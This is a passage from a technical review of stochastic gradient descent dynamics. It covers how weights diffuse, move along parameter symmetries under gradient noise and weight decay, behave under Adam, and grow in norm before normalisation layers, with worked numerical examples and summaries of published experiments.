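with the same v for every ρ above zero. At first this grows in proportion to k, like ordinary diffusion. After roughly 1/(ηρ) steps it levels off at 2v. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the displacement reaches the following shares of that limit:

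| Curvature ρ | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Over 10,000 steps, the weights appear to diffuse freely along the direction with curvature 0.01, although they can never go far along it. A network has many such directions, and together they can produce a power law. Multiplying the number of steps by ten lets the weights reach their limit in directions that are ten times flatter. If there are about six times as many of those, the total squared displacement also grows about sixfold, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.78, the value Chen and colleagues measured late in training, without momentum. The factor of six was chosen to match this exponent rather than measured, so testing the explanation would require the network's actual distribution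 of curvatures.

The formula also shows that, in a curved direction, raising the learning rate increases displacement by a smaller factor than it increases step length. At curvature 1, for example, raising the rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ makes the squared step length 100 times larger, but the squared displacement after 1,000 steps only about 66 times larger.

Without momentum, this kind of movement cannot have an exponent above 1. The displacement in each direction grows more and more slowly, so doubling the number of steps can at most double the total. The exponent can rise towards 1 over longer intervals, as displacement levels off in steep directions and shallow ones account for more of the growth. But over long intervals, Chen and colleagues' late curves had exponents above 1.

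Kunin and colleagues attribute exponents above 1 to directions in which friction prevents oscillation, where they argue velocities stay positively correlated for a long time. Their formula does not support this over thousands of steps. In a shallow direction with momentum of 0.9, the correlation mostly disappears within about ten steps and then becomes slightly negative, because the weights must eventually turn back. An exponent that stays above 1 therefore points to a cause outside the steady state, such as slow descent or directed motion caused by noise.

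### Does the noise vanish where the loss is flat?

In the last row of the table, the weights do not move. If the noise is proportional to the Hessian, an exactly flat direction has no force and no noise, so only weight decay or leftover velocity can move the weights along it. Kunin and colleagues therefore left such directions out of their analysis. Their theory explains anomalous diffusion entirely through curved directions, so anomalous diffusion alone is not evidence that weights wander along exactly flat ones.

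Flat directions can still have gradient noise. If one example's loss rises along a direction and another's falls by the same amount, the average loss is flat, but a minibatch containing only one of them still has a gradient along that direction. This cannot happen along a continuous symmetry, because every example's loss stays the same.

The theory in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* allows for such leftover noise by including a small constant ε, which it assumes rather than derives. For SGD without momentum, it takes the noise to be proportional to ρ + ε, where ρ is the curvature. In sharp directions, the variance of the weights again levels off at a value that does not depend on curvature. In a nearly flat direction, the variance after n steps is roughly proportional to η²n(ρ + ε), where η is the learning rate. The weights therefore diffuse without limit along an exactly flat direction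 if ε is positive, but stay put if ε is zero.

Experiments haven't settled whether this movement is a random walk. The largest one started 50 independent SGD runs from the same point in a language model with 6.6 million weights. In the 20 sharpest directions, the variance levelled off at about the same value regardless of curvature, and that value rose in proportion to the learning rate. This supports the equal-variance prediction, but it isn't evidence about flat directions. In a smaller model, the variance was still growing in some directions, but these could be slightly curved directions where it had not yet levelled off.

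Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, argue that noise is not simply proportional to curvature. Part of the problem is that multiplying the loss by 10 makes the Hessian 10 times larger but the noise covariance 100 times larger, so the constant linking them depends on the scale of the loss.

The usual argument that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian applies to cross-entropy and requires the network's predicted probabilities to match the true distribution of labels. Each training example has one fixed label, so the network would have to give that label a probability of exactly 1, which is impossible with finite weights. Zhang and colleagues instead derive the noise from the Hessians of individual examples. The full Hessian is the average of these, while the noise covariance is approximately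 proportional to the average of their squares, so examples with high curvature have more weight in the noise covariance than in the Hessian.

Zhang and colleagues measured the noise variance and the curvature ρ within single fully connected layers, in the 1,000 steepest directions. The noise variance grew as a power of the curvature, with an exponent close to 1 for squared error and up to about 1.4 for cross-entropy. An exponent of 1 would give the weights equal variance in all directions. At 1.4, their variance would be proportional to ρ^0.4, so a direction 100 times flatter would have about one-sixth of the variance. The noise would then fall faster than the curvature, leaving even less random movement in nearly flat directions. But the measurements excluded the flattest part of the spectrum, which matters most for deciding whether the movement is a random walk.

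All of these calculations approximate the loss by a quadratic function, whose valleys are straight. In a curved valley, noise across the valley can still move the weights along it, as happens in the two-weight model.

### Shuffled data and steady movement

Most theories also assume that SGD draws each minibatch independently, but training usually shuffles the data and uses every example once per epoch. If the weights change little during an epoch, the minibatch gradients average to the full gradient, so the noise adds up to zero. Later minibatches are therefore likely to undo a random push along a nearly flat direction before the epoch ends.

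Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated how much this restricts the weights. The effect is small in directions with curvature above

3(1 − β) / (ηM)

where M is the number of minibatches per epoch. Below this crossover, if noise is proportional to curvature, the variance of the weights is too.

Kühn and Rosenow tested the prediction on LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 137,000 weights. They trained it to 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, then continued for 20 epochs at a constant learning rate and tracked the weights along the 5,000 steepest Hessian directions. With their settings, the crossover was at a curvature of about 0.43. Above it, the variance of the weights was roughly constant. Below it, the variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.08, close to the predicted exponent of 1. The same formula gives a crossover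 of about 0.6 for Kunin and colleagues' ResNet-18, so the 30 directions they measured were probably too steep to show the effect. Kühn and Rosenow did not measure LeNet's remaining 132,000 directions, most of which are presumably flatter.

Before calculating these variances, they had to subtract a steady movement from the weights' path. This movement was approximately linear in time over the 20 epochs and substantial compared with the noise, but it was less regular over longer periods. It is the most direct evidence here that late movement is partly directed. The cause is unclear because the network used weight decay and could also still reduce its cross-entropy loss by making more confident predictions.

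### A fractal loss landscape

Chen and colleagues instead attribute the anomalous diffusion to the shape of the loss landscape. They propose that the loss surface is fractal, meaning it has bumps and slopes at many scales. SGD would then take mostly short steps, with occasional long ones where the surface is steep, and would spread faster than in ordinary diffusion.

To test this, they compared the loss at pairs of points along the training path. On a fractal surface, the mean squared difference in loss grows as a power of the distance between the points, with an exponent between 0 and 2. Early in training they found an exponent of 1.8 over distances from 0.4 to 10. This is weak evidence of roughness because 1.8 is close to 2, the exponent for a smooth slope, where the loss difference is proportional to distance. The points also all came from SGD's path, so they may not represent the surrounding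 landscape.

Their simulation is better evidence that a fractal surface could have this effect. They ran noisy gradient descent on artificial two-dimensional fractal surfaces, using ordinary Gaussian noise. The simulated particle spread faster than in normal diffusion until it entered a wide minimum, and slower afterwards. On a smoothed random surface it got stuck, and on a simple bowl its squared displacement grew almost as the square of time. But Chen and colleagues selected surfaces that contained a wide minimum, and they acknowledge that a two-dimensional model may not carry over to real networks.

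Even if the explanation is right for early training, it does not account for movement after the loss levels off. In the late phase, the mean squared difference in loss hardly depended on distance, so the fractal pattern had disappeared. Chen and colleagues attribute the slow diffusion in this phase to a flatter region where the gradient fluctuates less. This is compatible with weights slowly approaching their limits in many shallow directions.

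### Heavy-tailed gradient noise

Another possibility is that the gradient noise has occasional huge values. In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, Simsekli, Sagun and Gurbuzbalaban (2019) reported that the noise was far from Gaussian in every network they tested, and that larger minibatches made little difference. They proposed modelling it with α-stable distributions, a family in which extreme values become more common as the tail index α falls. The distribution is Gaussian at α = 2 and has infinite variance below that. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adds that the tail index falls rapidly at the start of training, and that accuracy jumps when the index reaches its lowest value.

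Where the loss is flat, n independent steps of this kind typically produce a squared distance proportional to n^(2/α). With α = 1.5, taking ten times as many steps would increase the squared distance about 22-fold, compared with tenfold in ordinary diffusion. Heavy-tailed noise could therefore help explain unusually fast movement, but not the slower-than-normal diffusion that several studies found late in training.

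The evidence for heavy tails is also disputed. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) applied four statistical methods to the gradient noise in its own experiments and consistently found light tails. Chen and colleagues fitted α-stable distributions to minibatch gradients and obtained a tail index of about 1.1 at the start of training and 1.6 at the end. However, such a fit combines many weights and steps, and a mixture of Gaussians with different widths has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. The result therefore does not show that the noise in any one weight is heavy-tailed.

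The weights can have heavy tails even when the gradient noise does not. Minibatches differ in curvature as well as in slope, so each step multiplies the weights' distance from the minimum by a random factor. A run of large factors can carry the weights unusually far. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) shows that in linear regression this random multiplication is the main source of heavy tails, which would not appear if the factor were fixed. The paper still supports using models driven by heavy-tailed noise.

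*Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (2024) challenges that preference. Its model uses ordinary Brownian noise and still produces heavy-tailed weights, with a tail index close to that of SGD on real data. Occasional large movements of the weights therefore don't require heavy-tailed gradient noise.

### Degeneracy and the local learning coefficient

The theory in *Almost Bayesian* links slow diffusion to the amount of low-loss space around a solution. Its measure of this is the local learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, this volume shrinks approximately as

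V(ε) ∝ ε^Λ

and the exponent Λ is the local learning coefficient. In a direction with ordinary curvature, the width of the low-loss region is proportional to √ε, so the direction adds ½ to the coefficient. An exactly flat direction adds nothing. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of distance adds ¼. The two-weight model has a coefficient of ½ everywhere on the curve uw = 1, because it has one curved direction and one flat one. For a language model with about a million weights, *Almost Bayesian* estimates a coefficient of 32, whereas an ordinary bowl with that many dimensions would have 500,000.

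The theory compares SGD to a fluid spreading through porous rock, where dead ends and narrow passages slow it down. The coefficient measures how much low-loss space there is, and the spectral dimension measures how quickly SGD spreads through it. The exponent of the squared displacement is the spectral dimension divided by the coefficient. For three small language models that continued training on their original data, this exponent was between 0.63 and 0.98. For a ResNet-18, with a spectral dimension of 0.57 and a coefficient of 72.05, it was about 0.008, so ten times as many steps would hardly have increased the distance.

 

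These fits are a weaker test than they appear, because *Almost Bayesian* does not measure the spectral dimension independently. It fits a power law to the displacement and calculates the spectral dimension from the fitted exponent and the coefficient. The good fits show that a power law describes the movement, but the formula would have allowed any exponent. The theory also predicts that the spectral dimension cannot exceed the coefficient. The measurements agree, but because of how the spectral dimension is calculated, this only means that the weights spread no faster than in ordinary diffusion.

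In networks trained on MNIST with large minibatches and low learning rates, the average coefficient correlated strongly with the total distance the weights moved. This more independent result supports some link between degeneracy and movement, although differences in training settings could have affected both.

The coefficient also ignores the size of the curvature, which matters most in Kunin and colleagues' explanation. Under its exact definition, a direction with curvature 0.001 adds ½, the same as one with curvature 200. Yet at a given learning rate, the weights take 200,000 times as long to reach their limit in the shallower direction. One of the theory's results also assumes that the weights diffuse equally fast along all degenerate directions. If gradient noise disappears wherever the loss is exactly flat, they would not diffuse along those directions at all.

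## What moves weights along a continuous symmetry?

Gradient noise can move weights along a continuous symmetry, even though it never points in that direction. It pushes the weights across the orbit in straight steps, and because the surface is curved, each step also leaves them slightly further along the orbit. For rescaling symmetries, these displacements add up to directed motion that usually stops at one point on the orbit. Weight decay also causes directed motion along these orbits. Researchers know much less about movement along rotational symmetries, or about movement under Adam, the optimiser that trains most language models.

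### Why the noise is perpendicular to the orbit

In the two-weight model, rescaling leaves the loss ℓ on each example unchanged, so ℓ(λu, w/λ) = ℓ(u, w) for every positive λ. Differentiating both sides with respect to λ and setting λ = 1 gives

u ∂ℓ/∂u − w ∂ℓ/∂w = 0

so the gradient on each example is perpendicular to (u, −w), the direction of the orbit. The minibatch gradient and the full gradient are both averages of such gradients, so they are perpendicular to the orbit too, and so is the difference between them, which is the gradient noise. The argument works for any continuous symmetry and any data. It doesn't need the assumption that noise is proportional to curvature.

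### Conserved quantities

The same equation explains why noiseless training keeps u² − w² constant. With infinitesimal steps, u and w change at the rates −∂L/∂u and −∂L/∂w, where L is the loss over the whole training set, so

d(u² − w²)/dt = −2(u ∂L/∂u − w ∂L/∂w) = 0

Training can therefore only move the weights along a hyperbola until they reach the curve uw = 1. If they start at (2, 0.2), where the imbalance u² − w² is 3.96, noiseless training takes them to about (2.05, 0.49), where the imbalance is still 3.96.

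*Neural Mechanics* (2020) derived conserved quantities for translation, scaling and rescaling symmetries. The table also includes the invertible-matrix symmetry of attention. The last column describes plain SGD without weight decay.

| Symmetry | Quantity that noiseless training conserves | Effect of gradient noise |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one vector to all the weight vectors that feed a softmax | Sum of those weight vectors | None |
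| Scaling weights before normalisation | Squared length of the weights | The length grows |
| Rescaling a ReLU neuron | Squared length of its incoming weights and bias, minus that of its outgoing weights | Motion towards a balance point |
| Transforming queries and keys by an invertible matrix | The matrix W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ | Motion towards a balance point, except along rotations |

### What a finite step does

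A real SGD step has a finite length. If g is the derivative of the minibatch loss with respect to the product uw, the chain rule gives the gradient as (gw, gu), so the step changes u to u − ηgw and w to w − ηgu. When we square the new weights and subtract, the terms proportional to η cancel, which leaves

new (u² − w²) = (1 − η²g²) × old (u² − w²)

Suppose the weights are at (2, 0.5), where u² − w² = 3.75. If ηg = 0.1, the step takes them to (1.95, 0.3), and if ηg = −0.1, it takes them to (2.05, 0.7). These points are on opposite sides of the curve uw = 1, but u² − w² is 3.7125 at both. Noise that averages to zero therefore has a systematic effect, because squaring removes its sign. u² − w² shrinks as long as η|g| is below √2, which at a learning rate of 0.01 means |g| below about 141.

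For example, suppose each label is y = x plus random noise, x and the noise both have variance 1, and each minibatch has one example. Once uw is close to 1, g² averages about 4. With η = 0.01, each step then multiplies u² − w² by about 0.9996, which gives a half-life of ln 2/0.0004, or about 1,730 steps. After one half-life, weights that started at (2, 0.5) are near (1.52, 0.66). An error in the product uw shrinks much faster, with an initial half-life of about 8 steps.

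In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran SGD four times with these settings. Each run fell quickly onto the curve uw = 1 and then moved slowly along it. Depending on where it started, it settled near (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the balanced points of the curve's two branches.

### Noiseless descent, SGD and artificial noise

The same formula applies to gradient descent without noise, but g approaches zero as the weights approach the curve, so u² − w² stops shrinking. On the path from (2, 0.2) with a learning rate of 0.01, u² − w² falls by less than 0.1% in total.

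SGD keeps shrinking the quantity because g varies between minibatches. In the two-weight model, weaker noise slows the approach to balance but does not change where it ends. Ziyin and colleagues therefore emphasise that even very weak noise makes SGD's long-run behaviour differ from that of noiseless descent by more than a small correction.

By contrast, independent Gaussian noise on each weight makes u² − w² wander randomly. If every step adds noise with standard deviation s to u and w, the resulting change in u² − w² has mean zero and standard deviation about 2s√(u² + w²). Near (1, 1) with s = 0.01, this is about 0.028 per step, so after 10,000 steps u² − w² has typically moved by about 3. Nothing returns it to zero, and the random changes get larger as the weights move away from balance.

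In simulations of this model, Ziyin and colleagues found that SGD had reached a stable distribution after 500 steps, with most of its spread across the valley. Under Gaussian noise, most of the spread was along the valley, and it was still growing. The normal diffusion that Kerr Winter and Janssen measured under Gaussian noise is therefore not evidence that SGD diffuses along symmetry orbits.

### The law of balance

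When u and w are vectors, such as a ReLU neuron's outgoing and incoming weights, the conserved quantity is the difference between their squared lengths. Ziyin and colleagues proved that, in their continuous-time approximation of SGD, it changes at the rate

d(|u|² − |w|²)/dt = T(N_u − N_w)

where T is the learning rate divided by the minibatch size. N_u is the variance of a single example's gradient, added up over the components of u, and N_w is the same for w. They call this the law of balance. The equation has no random term, because the noise is perpendicular to the orbit.

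The group of weights with the noisier gradient grows relative to the other, which evens out the noise. Multiplying u by λ and dividing w by λ divides the gradient for u by λ and multiplies the gradient for w by λ. The noise levels N_u and N_w then become N_u/λ² and λ²N_w, which are equal only when λ⁴ = N_u/N_w. In the two-weight model at (2, 0.5), N_u/N_w is 1/16, so λ = ½ and the balance point is (1, 1). If only one noise level is zero, there is no finite balance point and the weights keep moving along the orbit.

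Two layers can have balanced gradient noise without having equal lengths. Ziyin and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 20 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 20 outputs to reproduce its input from noisy labels. The total gradient noise in the two layers became equal, as the law predicts, but their squared lengths became only roughly equal. They also proved that, with label noise in every output, the noise matrices in the law have full rank for every neuron that activates on some inputs, which rules out a common way for the directed motion to stop early.

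### Noise equilibrium

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the result to any symmetry that moves the weights θ in the direction Aθ, where A is a symmetric matrix. For rescaling, A has entries of +1 for u and −1 for w. For scaling before normalisation, A is the identity matrix. The conserved quantity is Q = θᵀAθ. If the loss includes a weight-decay penalty γ|θ|², then under SGD

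dQ/dt = T·tr(AC) − 4γQ

where C is the covariance of the gradient noise. The factors here follow from the same approximation as the law of balance, in which one SGD step takes time η.

The term tr(AC) compares the noise in the directions that the symmetry transformation stretches with the noise in those it shrinks. Moving the weights a distance λ along the orbit multiplies each example's gradient by the matrix e^(−λA). This weakens the noise in the stretched directions and strengthens it in the shrunken ones, so the rate of change of Q falls steadily as λ increases. This rate can therefore be zero at only one point on the orbit, unless it is zero everywhere. Because Q increases with λ, the weights move from either side towards that point, which is called the noise equilibrium.

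The equilibrium can lie at infinity. Scaling the weights before a normalisation layer stretches every direction, so no noise opposes their growth. Without weight decay, their norm grows indefinitely.

Reaching equilibrium usually takes much longer than learning. The number of steps is proportional to 1/η for learning and to B/η² for reaching equilibrium, where B is the minibatch size. In the worked example, either increasing the minibatch size from 1 to 100 or cutting the learning rate tenfold lengthens the half-life from 1,730 steps to about 173,000. Lowering the learning rate therefore slows this directed motion as sharply as it slows diffusion, and more sharply than it slows motion under a constant push from the gradient. If T is small, the weights start moving noticeably along the orbit only after the loss has levelled off, but if T is large, they stay close to equilibrium from early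 in training.

Weight decay can shrink u² − w² faster than the noise does. In the two-weight model, shrinking both weights by a fraction f at each step shrinks u² − w² by a fraction of about 2f. A decay coefficient of 10⁻⁴ and a learning rate of 0.01 make f one millionth, so weight decay alone halves u² − w² in about 350,000 steps. The noise shrinks it 200 times faster than this with single-example minibatches, and at about the same rate with minibatches of 256.

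In this model, weight decay and gradient noise move the weights to the same point. *Learning the identity* explains this with the entropic loss, which is the ordinary loss plus a term proportional to the average squared length of the minibatch gradient. On the curve uw = 1, the extra term is (η/B)(u² + w²), which has the same form as a weight-decay penalty. In larger networks, weight decay pushes layers towards equal length while the noise pushes them towards equally noisy gradients, so the weights settle between the two.

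### Tests of the theory

The most precise tests use linear networks, for which the theory gives exact predictions. Ziyin and colleagues trained networks with a first-layer matrix W and a second-layer matrix U on noisy linear data. At the best fit without weight decay, an equilibrium should satisfy

WΣ_xWᵀ / tr(Σ_x) = UᵀΣ_εU / tr(Σ_ε)

where Σ_x and Σ_ε are the covariance matrices of the inputs and the label noise. The left side describes how the hidden neurons' activity varies with the input. The right side describes how label noise reaches those neurons through the second layer.

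In a network with 30 inputs, 40 hidden neurons and 30 outputs, SGD made the corresponding matrices nearly equal, entry by entry. Gradient descent from the same starting weights ended more than ten times as far from the prediction. In a larger experiment, SGD matched the prediction across learning rates, minibatch sizes and data dimensions. When half of the input components varied more than the other half, SGD gave the two layers unequal lengths, as predicted, whereas gradient descent with weight decay always made the lengths equal. The remaining discrepancies were smaller at lower learning rates, which suggests that they came from the continuous-time approximation.

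These experiments also show that the directed motion does not always reduce curvature. In the two-weight model, the balance point is the flattest point on its branch, but in the linear networks, SGD moved to flatter solutions for some input distributions and sharper ones for others.

In a related experiment with a rank-one matrix factorisation, training diverged at a learning rate of 0.008. When Ziyin and colleagues started at 0.001 and raised the rate to 0.008 after 5,000 steps, training stayed stable, because the noise had already moved the weights to a less curved region. This may partly explain why learning-rate warm-up, a gradual increase at the start of training, helps larger networks, but the experiment is far too small to establish that.

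For deep linear networks, the theory predicts that all layers except the first and last become rotations multiplied by a common factor. In networks trained on MNIST without weight decay, the intermediate layers did converge to the same length, even when their initial lengths differed.

The evidence for nonlinear networks is less exact. Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer tanh network to reproduce 40-dimensional inputs, with five times as much label-noise variance in one output as in each of the others. After 10,000 steps, the two sides of the predicted equation looked similar under SGD and different under gradient descent. Networks with ReLU and two other activation functions gave similar results under SGD. The tanh result is encouraging because tanh networks have no exact rescaling symmetry and behave like linear ones only when their signals are small. But the comparison is mostly visual,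 and the task is close to the linear one.

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* tests a small six-layer transformer trained to predict characters in Shakespeare's text over 20,000 steps of plain SGD, without weight decay or dropout. For each group of attention heads, the paper tracks the conserved matrix for the queries and keys and the equivalent matrix for the values and outputs. For comparison, it also tracks the sums of the same terms, which training does not conserve.

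Many of the conserved matrices changed less than the sums, especially those for queries and keys. In two layers, the value–output matrices did so only during the first 5,000 steps. Conservation is therefore a reasonable short-term approximation in this transformer, but it becomes less accurate over time. This agrees with *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025), which proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of steps at a constant learning rate. The experiment doesn't show whether the weights were approaching a noise equilibrium, because it measured only how far the matrices had moved from their starting values.

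### When the noise disappears

The directed motion stops early if the network fits every training example exactly, because the gradient noise disappears and u² − w² stays at the value it has reached. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* found the same thing for deep linear networks without label noise. As the network learns each independent component of the task, the noise associated with that component rises and then falls to zero. The weights end up at the same solution as under gradient descent without noise.

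Ziyin and colleagues argue that this exception is irrelevant to large language models, because there is far more text than the models could fit exactly. Most current models have a large number of training tokens per weight, which supports this argument. The same words can also have several plausible continuations, so some gradient noise remains even for a model with the best possible predictions. The exception could matter a great deal for small image classifiers that fit all their data.

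The continuous-time theory also leaves out some fluctuations. It treats the conserved quantity as changing smoothly, but each step of actual SGD changes it by a random amount that depends on the minibatch. In the two-weight model, these changes vanish at balance, because each step multiplies u² − w² by a factor and u² − w² is already zero. In larger networks, they generally don't vanish, and Ziyin and colleagues expect the quantity to keep fluctuating around its equilibrium like a particle in a well. The equilibrium can move while other weights are still being learned.

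### Rotations

The theorem does not cover rotations. A rotation also moves the weights in a direction Aθ, but its matrix A is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. This makes θᵀAθ zero at every θ, so the formula for the conserved quantity always gives zero and noise cannot change it.

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* shows that a symmetry has a corresponding conserved quantity only if its direction of motion is the gradient of some function, so no formula can give one for every symmetry. Rescaling meets this condition because its direction, (u, −w), is the gradient of ½(u² − w²). Rotating a pair of weights (a, b) moves them in the direction (−b, a), which is not the gradient of any function. For a linear network made from two 2 × 2 matrices, the paper finds four independent continuous symmetries but only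 three independent conserved quantities, and the remaining symmetry is a rotation.

In attention, rotations make up about half of the dimensions of continuous symmetry. For a head of dimension 64 without rotary position encoding, the query and key weights have 4,096 symmetry dimensions but only 2,080 independent conserved quantities. The other 2,016 dimensions are rotations. Rotary encoding reduces the symmetry to 64 dimensions, of which 32 are rotations.

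Gradient noise is perpendicular to the rotation direction at every point, but the weights can still rotate over time. In *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022), Zhao and colleagues derived a law for networks with rotation symmetry, which they compare to the conservation of angular momentum. Such a law restricts how the weights can move at each moment but doesn't confine them to a fixed set of positions. A falling cat with zero angular momentum can turn over by changing its shape in a cycle, and a series of small weight changes can similarly produce a net rotation.

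*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) found this kind of movement in a linear model of the olfactory system. The model trained continuously on randomly drawn examples, with no added noise. Under weight decay, the weights could still rotate freely but could not rescale freely. The network's internal response to each stimulus followed a random walk on a high-dimensional sphere, with smaller fluctuations around it that did not build up. SGD can therefore make weights diffuse along rotations rather than move towards a fixed point.

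Other results also suggest that noise has no preferred rotation. Arditi and colleagues trained two-layer linear networks to reproduce their input when the label noise differed between outputs. Their theory predicts that the first layer stretches each input direction by the fourth root of the noise variance, so 16 times the variance gives twice the stretch. The trained networks closely matched this prediction. But the theory allows any rotation of the hidden layer, provided the second layer reverses it.

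Weight decay can remove this freedom if it penalizes some rotations more than others. Arditi and colleagues used residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input, so weight decay pulls the layer as a whole towards leaving its input unchanged. With equal label noise in every output, the layers became nearly pure rotations or reflections in all 16 runs, with or without weight decay. Weight decay also brought them close to the identity, which means almost no rotation. In an ordinary linear network, the weight-decay penalty is the same for every rotation, so it would not have this effect.

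### Adam

All these results assume plain SGD, and they may not carry over to Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *Transformative or Conservative?* studies a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient component. In the two-weight model with both weights positive, gw and gu have the same sign, so each step changes u and w by the same amount. The conserved quantity is now u − w, and neither finite steps nor gradient noise can change it.

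Weights at (2, 0.5) would therefore jitter around that point indefinitely instead of moving towards (1, 1). Full Adam should behave similarly while the weights change slowly, because it divides a running average of each gradient by that gradient's typical size, which largely cancels the factors of u and w. AdamW, a common variant, also shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step. In this simple model, that weight decay would bring the two weights into balance, as noise does under SGD, but it is unclear how far this applies to whole layers.

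Unlike SGD, Adam can also move weights along the symmetry that shifts every logit, or softmax input, by the same amount. For each example, the gradients for the output weight vectors sum to zero, so SGD without weight decay never changes the sum of those vectors. Adam rescales each gradient component separately, so its updates need not sum to zero. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) reports an average logit of −46.83 for a model trained with Adam. This large offset is consistent with movement along the symmetry, although the average logit also depends on the activations that feed the output layer.

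For rotations, Adam differs from gradient descent at the first step. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function, with one copy's query and key coordinates rotated relative to the other's. The two copies kept computing the same function under gradient descent, apart from rounding errors. Under Adam, they diverged immediately, about 10,000 times as far as two copies that differed only by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, their query–key products differed by 56%.

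The same thing happened with low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices added to a finished model to fine-tune it. Adam squares each gradient component separately, so the result depends on which coordinates the weights use, although reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference. Singh's experiments show that, under Adam, the starting position on a rotation orbit can affect which function the network eventually learns. They do not show whether Adam moves the weights towards particular rotations.

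## Why do weight norms grow, and what stops them?

The norm of a set of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. When a normalisation layer follows the weights, every SGD step increases their norm slightly, and the norm keeps growing unless weight decay or an explicit limit stops it. Other weights grow because larger weights lower the loss. This growth changes the network's outputs, so it does not follow a symmetry orbit. Both kinds of growth can occur in language models, where they are hard to tell apart.

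### Growth by Pythagoras

Scaling the weights w before a normalisation layer leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient g is perpendicular to w. The old weights, the step and the new weights therefore form a right-angled triangle. For plain SGD without weight decay, Pythagoras' theorem gives

|new w|² = |w|² + η²|g|²

where η is the learning rate. The squared norm can only rise, and noise that averages to zero raises it as much as a consistent gradient of the same size.

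The gradient also shrinks as the weights grow. If the weights are twice as long, a given step turns them through half the angle, so it changes the loss half as much. If G is the length of the gradient at norm 1, its length at norm |w| is G/|w|. Each step then adds η²G²/|w|² to the squared norm, which adds about 2η²G² to the fourth power of the norm. If G stays constant, then after n steps

|w|⁴ ≈ |w₀|⁴ + 2η²G²n

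where w₀ is the starting point. In the long run, the norm grows as the fourth root of the number of steps, so doubling it takes 16 times as many steps.

Only the direction of these weights affects the network's function. Each step turns them by about ηG/|w|² radians, and researchers call η/|w|² the effective learning rate. Norm growth therefore slows learning just as lowering the learning rate would.

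For example, suppose the weights start at norm 1, with G = 1 and η = 0.1. After 10,000 steps the fourth power of the norm is 1 + 0.02 × 10,000 = 201, so the norm is about 3.8. The effective learning rate has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.007.

### The equilibrium with weight decay

Weight decay with coefficient λ multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, which removes about 2ηλ|w|² from the squared norm. As the weights grow, decay removes more and the gradient adds less. The two balance when

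|w|⁴ = ηG²/(2λ)

and at that norm each step turns the weights by √(2ηλ) radians. The size of the gradient has cancelled out of this angle. In the example, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ gives an equilibrium norm of about 3.2 and a turn of 0.01 radians per step.

| Steps | Norm without decay | Turn per step | Norm with decay | Turn per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.022 | 2.1 | 0.023 |
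| 10,000 | 3.8 | 0.0071 | 3.1 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 6.7 | 0.0022 | 3.2 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.9 | 0.0007 | 3.2 | 0.010 |

This is a case of the general fixed-point theorem of Ziyin and colleagues. Van Laarhoven (2017) derived the same equilibrium norm by assuming that the weights had almost stopped changing. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Spherical Motion Dynamics* that this assumption contradicts the result, because weights that turn by a fixed angle at every step have not converged. They prove that the norm can settle long before learning finishes if the average squared value of G changes slowly.

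If the steps are pure noise, weight decay also turns the weights further from their starting direction. Without decay, the weights' component along that direction stays at 1 on average while their norm grows to about 6.7 over 100,000 steps, so the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions is about 1/6.7, or 0.15. With decay, the cosine is about 0.002, so almost no trace of the starting direction remains.

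The equilibrium also requires that the gradient not vanish. In *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, Li, Lyu and Arora (2020) trained a 32-layer residual network with weight decay on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all 1,000 at every step. The network easily reached 100% training accuracy but could not stay there. Near zero loss the gradient was tiny, so weight decay kept shrinking the weights. This raised the effective learning rate until a step raised the loss sharply again, and the cycle repeated.

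### Experiments on the equilibrium

Wan and colleagues trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet at a constant learning rate of η = 0.2 with a weight decay of λ = 10⁻⁴. The theory predicts a turn of 0.0063 radians per step for plain SGD. With a momentum coefficient β, it predicts √(2ηλ/(1 + β)), or 0.0046 radians at β = 0.9. In the convolutional layer they plotted, both the turns and the norms closely matched the theory. The turn is the stronger test because its prediction used only the training settings, while predicting the norm required measuring the gradient.

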